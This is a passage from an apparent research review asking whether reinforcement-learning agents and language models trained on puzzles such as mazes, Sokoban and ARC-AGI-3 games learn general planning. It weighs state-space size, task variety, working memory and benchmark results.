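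Curricula also help less consistently than the first PAIRED results suggest. In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), agents were tested on a medium-sized version of ACCEL's large test mazes. Agents trained with PAIRED had a success rate of 32%, compared with 45% for agents trained on random levels and 88% and 93% for those trained with two versions of ACCEL.

More recent methods have mainly improved training speed and reliability. *TRACED* (2025) also considers how much training on one level helps with others. Halfway through training, its median success rate on unfamiliar mazes was higher than ACCEL's at the end. In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a method called PATH solved nearly all of 1,000 new grids, but these came from the same design space as the training levels, so this was an easier test than ACCEL's large mazes. Both papers measure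 success rates, which can't show whether the agents planned or followed walls.

### Varying the goals as well

A curriculum of mazes varies the layout but not the task. DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team also varied the goals and the other players in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Their agents trained in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds, and the final generation played about 700,000 different games. The agents could often make progress in games they had never played, including versions of hide and seek. The researchers describe behaviours such as trying things out and changing course when something didn't work. Planning could produce these behaviours, but so could general-purpose heuristics.

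In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team trained an agent called AdA to improve over several attempts at an unfamiliar XLand task. AdA adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and richer training tasks. It adapted from experience with its weights fixed, and the researchers measured this adaptation by its scores.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built *Kinetix*, a 2D physics environment that can generate tens of millions of tasks, from moving a robot to playing simple video games. Their agent solved some human-designed tasks it had not trained on. Training it further on a difficult task also worked better than training a new agent from scratch. These experiments also measured performance rather than planning.

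These results are the strongest signs here that training on varied tasks helps agents with new goals, which mazes and Sokoban hardly test. But each task had a huge state space, and none of the projects compared it with a small one. The general behaviour in XLand or Kinetix could therefore come from the range of tasks, the size of each task's state space, or both.

### Larger grids

*Towards Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Common Sense* (2018) reports an early experiment that changed only the size of the grid. An agent started in the centre of one of three grids and had to collect a randomly placed object. As the grid grew, standard Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state, needed many more steps to learn. A method that used the object's position relative to the agent learned much faster on the larger grids. As in Mustakim and Lehnert's work on small abstractions,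 how the agent represented the problem mattered more than the number of squares. The experiment measured learning speed and did not test planning.

Zhao compared three agents in lava grids from 6×6 to 10×10. One was model-free. The other two planned with a learned model of the environment and a built-in tree search, and one of them could consider only eight objects at a time. All three did worse on unfamiliar levels as the grids grew, but the planner limited to eight objects declined more slowly than the other planner. Ignoring irrelevant objects seems to have helped more in larger grids.

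Larger worlds also have longer routes and more places to go wrong, so this result doesn't show that training in them makes planning worse. Separating the effect of training size from that of level difficulty would require testing networks trained at different sizes on the same levels. The grids are also small for testing the memory argument, since a 10×10 level has at most 400 combinations of position and direction, few enough for even a modest network to represent separately.

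Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that enlarging an environment can have opposite effects depending on its structure. They compared an agent trained by replaying past experience with the same kind of agent trained on experience generated by its learned model of the environment. Neither agent searches when it chooses a move.

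| Environment | What grows | Learned model compared with replay |
|---|---|---|
| ProcMaze, random mazes | Size of the maze | Better in the more complex mazes |
| ButtonGrid, switching on buttons | Number of buttons | Better with more buttons |
| OpenGrid, an empty grid with a fixed goal | Size of the grid | Increasingly worse |

The model in the first two rows is a simple neural network. In a maze, walking into a wall has the same effect everywhere, so a model can learn this from a few examples and apply it to new mazes. In OpenGrid, the input was a list with one entry for each square, which did not show which squares were neighbours. The model had to memorise the result of every move separately, and did so less accurately than replay, which stores what happened.

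Their theorem makes a similar point. Suppose an agent has observed a set of moves $D$. Let $H_B(D)$ be the possible value functions that are consistent with those moves. Let $H_M(D)$ be the value functions that remain if the agent first rules out every version of the environment's rules that contradicts $D$. Then

$$H_M(D) \subseteq H_B(D)$$

so learning the rules first can narrow down the values further. The two sets are equal if the result of each move could be anything, regardless of the results of other moves. A model is then no help, however many states there are.

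### More states or more variety?

ButtonGrid comes closest to the missing experiment. The grid is always 5×5, so researchers can use the same network with any number of buttons. Stepping on a button switches it on or off, and the agent earns a reward when every button is on. With $k$ buttons, there are $\binom{25}{k}$ possible layouts, each with up to $25 \times 2^k$ states.

| Buttons | States per layout, at most | Possible layouts |
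|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 200 | 2,300 |
| 4 | 400 | 12,650 |

Extra buttons therefore increase both the size of the state space and the variety of layouts, and variety grows much faster. If agents trained with more buttons had learned to plan more generally, we couldn't tell which increase was responsible. Adding boxes to randomly generated Sokoban levels would cause the same problem.

Fixing the number of training layouts would reduce the problem but not remove it, because a level with four buttons gives the agent more chances to learn what buttons do than a level with one. Young and colleagues suggest that this is why their simple model did unexpectedly badly with one and three buttons when each observation received little training. More objects could improve generalisation by providing more examples, even if the number of states had no effect. The researchers measured the reward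 the agents earned in ButtonGrid itself and did not test for plans or change the goal.

Researchers can also vary what the agent observes without changing the task. *PCGRL+* (2024) trained agents to design game levels by editing a map. Agents that saw only a small part of the map often generalised better, including to larger maps. An agent that saw only a 3×3 area could continue its design across a larger map. A rule that uses only nearby squares, such as dead-end filling, can work at any size. The study measured only the quality of the maps, not whether the agents planned.

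Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, lengthened the observations that a language model received during training by adding irrelevant text. In one-box Sokoban, the extra text left the states, moves and goal unchanged, so any benefit from it shouldn't be attributed to a larger state space. The text raised the average success rate on two unrelated tasks from about 18% to 23% for one starting model, and on three tasks from about 22% to 24% for another. Both models still did worse on those tasks than before the Sokoban training. The text seems to have limited the damage from specialising, though the researchers measured this only by success rates.

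The order of training sizes can also matter. *Scaling Up without Fading Out* (2025) compared agents trained on grids that grew from 5×5 to 15×15 with agents trained on grids of random size. The agents trained on growing grids learned faster and more steadily, and succeeded more often on 20×20 grids. The researchers combined the network with an explicit search for the 25×25 tests, so those results don't show how well the network could plan alone.

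### When designers supply the planning

In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2021) removed or changed parts of MuZero to test whether planning helps agents handle unfamiliar levels and tasks. Planning helped most during training, when it gave the agent better moves to imitate and more useful experience. It was not enough on its own to produce strong generalisation.

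Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, had more success on new Procgen levels. Planning, more training levels and an extra objective that improved its representation of the game all helped MuZero. These did not always help when the agent had to transfer to a new task in Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks. Both studies measured performance with and without a human-written planning procedure.

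A built-in search can fail to generalise when the learned values that guide it become misleading on unfamiliar levels, as happened in Zhao's lava grids. The search used a learned model to predict the results of moves, and chose which branch to explore next either at random or by following the network's value estimates. Both versions did well on familiar kinds of level, but random choice did significantly better on unfamiliar ones.

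In the same experiments, Zhao switched off planning in an agent that had been trained with it, and the agent still did better on unfamiliar levels than the model-free agent. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that much of the benefit of planning comes during training. It also means that good performance from a network trained alongside a planner is weak evidence that the network itself plans.

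### The size of the working memory

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied the number of training tasks and how much information networks could carry forward while running. They made new image-classification tasks by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels, then gave the network labelled examples of a task before it classified another image.

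Networks trained on few tasks tended to memorise them, but large enough networks trained on enough tasks learned a procedure that could learn an unfamiliar task from its examples. How well this worked depended more on the size of the network's working memory than on its number of weights.

This result fits the arguments from variety, since learning a general procedure became worthwhile when there were too many tasks to memorise. It also counts against a literal version of the memory argument, in which a network becomes more general because it runs out of space in its activations, since extra space helped here. However, the experiment measured how accurately networks learned to classify images, with no actions or future states to plan over. A planner might use additional memory to compare more routes, or to store more states and rely on a narrower method.

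## Language models trained by reinforcement learning on puzzles

A DRC trained on Sokoban can't attempt a shopping task or a maths problem, because its only input is a Sokoban board and its only output is a move. A language model receives every task as text, so researchers can train it on a grid puzzle and then test it on a very different task.

Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They first learn to predict a huge amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and reinforcement learning comes later. In a puzzle, the model reads a description of the board, writes some reasoning and a list of moves, and receives a reward if the moves work. Training makes the text from successful attempts more likely.

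Pretraining makes transfer harder to interpret. The pretraining data probably includes descriptions of search algorithms, and perhaps of Sokoban. If the model improves on another task after training on puzzles, that training may have taught it to plan, or when to use a planning ability it already had.

### Written reasoning as working memory

Garriga-Alonso's argument depends on a network having a fixed number of activations in which to hold states. A language model can reread what it has written, and each new token adds activations that the model can use to generate later tokens. Its working memory therefore grows as it writes, up to the longest text it can handle.

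A language model still couldn't list all 38 million states of an open four-box Sokoban level in practice, but it could write out a depth-first search, which needs far less memory. It also gets far more sequential computation than the DRC's nine layers per move, because each token it writes takes another pass through the network. A large state space therefore doesn't rule out systematic search for a language model, provided it has room to write. This means a shortage of activations is no longer a good reason to expect the model to plan more generally.

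### Training on Sokoban and testing on other tasks

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) provides the most detailed before-and-after comparison. It trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with about seven billion weights, on 6×6 Sokoban levels with one box, and a second copy on a simplified Tetris with a 4×4 board. The table shows the percentage of test problems each model solved.

| Test task | Before training | Trained on Sokoban | Trained on Tetris |
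|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3% | 24.2% | 13.3% |
| Sokoban, 8×8 | 5.9% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Tetris, one type of block | 9.0% | 17.6% | 49.5% |
| Tetris, two types of block | 4.7% | 5.1% | 14.5% |
| Blocks World, in sentences | 64.7% | 64.1% | 66.2% |
| Blocks World, as a list | 17.9% | 32.7% | 21.5% |
| Blocks World, as a 2D table | 9.0% | 29.5% | 15.2% |
| Maths word problems | 89.5% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
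| Database queries | 25.0% | 17.5% | 19.8% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 7.0% | 19.1% | 13.4% |

The improvement on larger Sokoban boards is small. It amounts to 23 levels out of 256 instead of 15, which could easily be chance.

The Blocks World results are probably weaker evidence of transfer than they look, because the three rows present the same kind of problem as a list, a table and sentences. Training on Sokoban helped a lot with the list and the table but not at all with the sentences. If the model had become better at planning how to stack blocks, we would expect some improvement in all three. It seems more likely that it became better at reading compact layouts.

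Other results also suggest that reading the board is a serious obstacle. In *lmgame-Bench*, a stronger model, o4-mini, scored 1.3 on Sokoban when given a picture of the board and 5.3 when given the coordinates of every object as text. Liu and colleagues found that training an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on Sokoban produced no useful improvement until they replaced the usual grid of symbols with coordinates.

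### Better planning or better formatting?

The scores in the table come from prompts that required the models to write down their thoughts before answering. The researchers also tested the models without this requirement, and the gains look different when the two sets of results are compared.

| | Thoughts required: before → after | No thoughts: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 | 11.3% → 24.2% | 21.1% → 24.6% |
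| Online shopping | 7.0% → 19.1% | 37.9% → 43.8% |

The models in the last column also trained without writing thoughts. On the shopping task, the untrained model answering directly did twice as well as the Sokoban-trained model writing its thoughts first. Much of the apparent transfer may therefore come from learning to cope with writing thoughts first, which had lowered the model's scores. Some gains remain when the models answer directly, including a rise from 1.6% to 34.4% in the easier version of Tetris.

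The researchers also trained a model only on maths problems, and it improved little or not at all in Sokoban, Tetris and Blocks World. This shows that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on the training task. But the maths prompts didn't use the format of the game prompts, so the maths model got no practice with that format. The Tetris model did, which makes it a better control. It gained about six percentage points on the table version of Blocks World, while the Sokoban model gained over 20. The Sokoban model therefore learned something extra that helped there, though this could again be a better way of reading grids.

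A 6×6 board with a wall around the edge has at most 16 free squares, so a level with one box has at most 240 states. If the memory argument is right, training on such a small puzzle should produce narrow planning, and these results are compatible with that. However, nobody trained the same model on four-box levels for comparison.

### When written reasoning fades

*lmgame-Bench* used a training system that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed in *RAGEN*. Their own experiments used a much smaller model, with half a billion weights. In the best setting for Sokoban, the model solved 33.6% of ordinary levels, 31.6% of levels where unfamiliar symbols stood for the walls and boxes, and 6.6% of levels with larger boards. It also solved 18.4% of levels in FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into holes. The comparison doesn't include the untrained model, so we can't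 tell how much of the FrozenLake score came from practising Sokoban.

The model's written reasoning got shorter during training, falling from 307 tokens to about 90 over 200 steps in Sokoban. A version trained to answer without any written reasoning did about as well on ordinary levels, larger boards and FrozenLake, and better with the unfamiliar symbols (26.2% against 18.8%). Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward caused the decline, since it depended on the outcome and couldn't distinguish sound reasoning from lucky guesses. Written reasoning gives a model extra working memory, but this only helps with search if training leads the model to use it for that.

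Liu and colleagues found more benefit from written reasoning. It didn't always improve scores on the training task, but it was important for preserving performance on other tasks. They trained models on one of four environments at a time and tested them on the other three. Training on Sokoban led to better results in SciWorld, a simulated laboratory, than training on ALFWorld, whose household tasks resemble SciWorld much more closely.

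They attribute this partly to Sokoban's "planning complexity", estimated from how easily the model could reach the goal at the start of training and how many steps it took. This measures difficulty for a particular model rather than the number of states. Four environments are too few to establish the pattern, especially when Sokoban's planning complexity score (44.0) is so close to ALFWorld's (42.0). Since training generally hurt performance on the other tasks, the better training environments in this study were largely those that made the model forget less.

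### Newer experiments with more puzzles and harder tests

The lack of transfer to maths in *lmgame-Bench* is weak evidence, because the untrained model already solved nearly 90% of the problems. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) provides a better test. It trained a seven-billion-weight model only on constraint puzzles, which require finding values that satisfy a set of rules, and tested it on difficult maths and larger puzzle grids. The model first learned from worked examples, and then from reinforcement learning, whose effect was measured separately. Reinforcement learning improved the maths results, and a bonus for novel reasoning added another seven percentage points to the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts.

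This is evidence of transfer to another task, but constraint puzzles don't require a sequence of moves that change a board. The model may have learned to check its work or to deduce consequences more carefully, either of which would help in maths without any planning.

*GlyphBench* (2026) trained one model on 100 games with different rules. It then tested this model on 31 reasoning tasks against the untrained model and models trained on maths or code, which helps to control for general practice at problem-solving. The game-trained model did best on algebra, graphs, games and abstract visual puzzles, while the maths-trained model did best on geometry and a category called cognition. Training on games evidently taught some things that training on maths did not. But with 100 different games, we can't separate the effects of variety and large state spaces.

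*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports a small experiment on Sokoban. Ordinary training eventually made the model worse, as had happened in RAGEN. Training went better when the researchers mixed in levels that the model had to solve within two moves of the shortest solution. They made the boards for these levels one size smaller to avoid simply raising the difficulty. Changing what counts as a solution can therefore affect training even if the state space shrinks, though this result concerns learning Sokoban, not transfer to other tasks.

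### How success falls as puzzles grow

Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) found in *SokoBench* that reasoning models did consistently worse on simplified Sokoban levels once the solution needed more than 25 moves. They suggest that this reflects a fundamental limit on planning ahead. Giving the models tools to describe the puzzle in a formal planning language and pass it to a solver helped only modestly.

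A solver does the search itself, so a model that still fails has probably described the puzzle incorrectly or used the tool badly, which could explain the modest gain. Monti and colleagues tested models available by January 2026, and newer ones may manage longer solutions.

Long solutions also give a model more chances to slip. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it completes $n$ moves without error with probability

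$$p^n$$

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete 25 moves without error 78% of the time, 100 moves 37% of the time and 255 moves 8% of the time. Its success rate would fall steeply on longer puzzles even if it chose its moves by a rule that works at any length.

The best-known dispute concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which reported that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed as puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi grew larger. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $N$ disks takes $2^N - 1$ moves. Critics objected that models pick tokens partly at random, so a long list of moves is likely to contain a mistake.

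To test whether random choice of tokens caused the collapse, the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token. It then collapsed at eight disks, whereas with random choice it still solved 18.2% of attempts at that size and collapsed at nine. Random choice was therefore not the main cause. Accumulating mistakes could still explain the collapse, since the most likely token can also be wrong.

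*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing that the models understood the puzzle and failed only because they had to write out every move. It reports that several models were very accurate when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. The programs needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, while the full list would have had 32,767 moves. However, this program is a standard exercise, so the models could have remembered it from pretraining. The result shows that they know a method for every size of this puzzle, but not that they could work one out for an unfamiliar puzzle.

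The *Comment* also points out that a long solution need not be hard to find, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. The collapse in River Crossing supports this. In that puzzle, three pairs of people have to cross a river under restrictions on who may be left together. The solution takes only 11 moves, and because the six people and the boat are each on one of two banks, there are at most $2^7 = 128$ states. The eight-disk Tower of Hanoi has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ states and takes 255 moves, yet DeepSeek-R1 sometimes solved it. Neither the number of states nor the length of the solution explains where these models fail, so familiarity with the puzzle is probably important.

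### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released by the ARC Prize Foundation in March 2026, tests models on games they haven't seen, without explaining the rules or the goal. A model has to experiment to work out what its actions do and what the goal is, then plan how to reach it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 environments with no instructions.

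The score depends on how efficiently the model plays. If a human baseline takes $h$ actions on a level and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

so needing twice as many actions earns 25%. Thinking between actions is free. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved 1% of the games, since it might have solved more of them slowly.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.37%. A rescoring in April put a different model first, at 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for two later models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then reached 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for managing what the model remembers, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra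 on ARC-AGI-3*.

### What the model remembers between moves

Astra's two scores differ because the two harnesses, the software that connects the model to the game, let it carry different information from one action to the next. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses older parts of a long conversation. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before acting.

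| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Extra thinking made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter but usually helped a lot under standard conditions, perhaps because the model then had to work out again what it had failed to write down.

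An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, from The Decoder, reports that it scored 7.8% when the test discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning and summarised old context. The second score is almost five times the first, but OpenAI's post is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so OpenAI may have used a different baseline.

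More working memory helps these models in unfamiliar games. The tests changed only what a trained model could remember, so they don't directly contradict the memory argument, which is about what a network learns when memory is short during training. They do show that a low score can be misleading, because a model may have been able to plan but lost track of what it had discovered.

### What the scores say about planning

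Success in ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence of broad generalisation than the small networks' results, because the goals and rules vary from game to game. Astra also doesn't seem to succeed by trying everything, since with the Provider Adapter and maximum effort it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Some of Astra's notes contain explicit plans. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to parts of a mechanism. This is a plan in Taufeeque and colleagues' sense, but written in text instead of stored in activations. ARC Prize doesn't report the causal test of editing such notes to see whether Astra's actions change to match. The notes also don't show how Astra arrived at the plan, and OpenAI hides the rest of Astra's reasoning.

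Astra's method is easier to see in another setup, where it could write and run code. In a maze-like game with guards, it wrote a maze solver, then added rules for combat and a model of the guards' patrols. It also wrote search algorithms for some games. These programs certainly searched, but the computer ran the search and stored the states outside the network. Astra itself worked out the rules and wrote a suitable program. This is a very general skill, and much of it could come from the code Astra read in pretraining.

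It is also unclear why scores rose so quickly. Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the benchmark's format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles, though the company hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 worked out the rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

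That pattern could result from training on many games of the same kind, or from a model that plans well but has trouble inferring unusual rules. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could give models the rules in advance and compare how well they plan in familiar and unfamiliar games.
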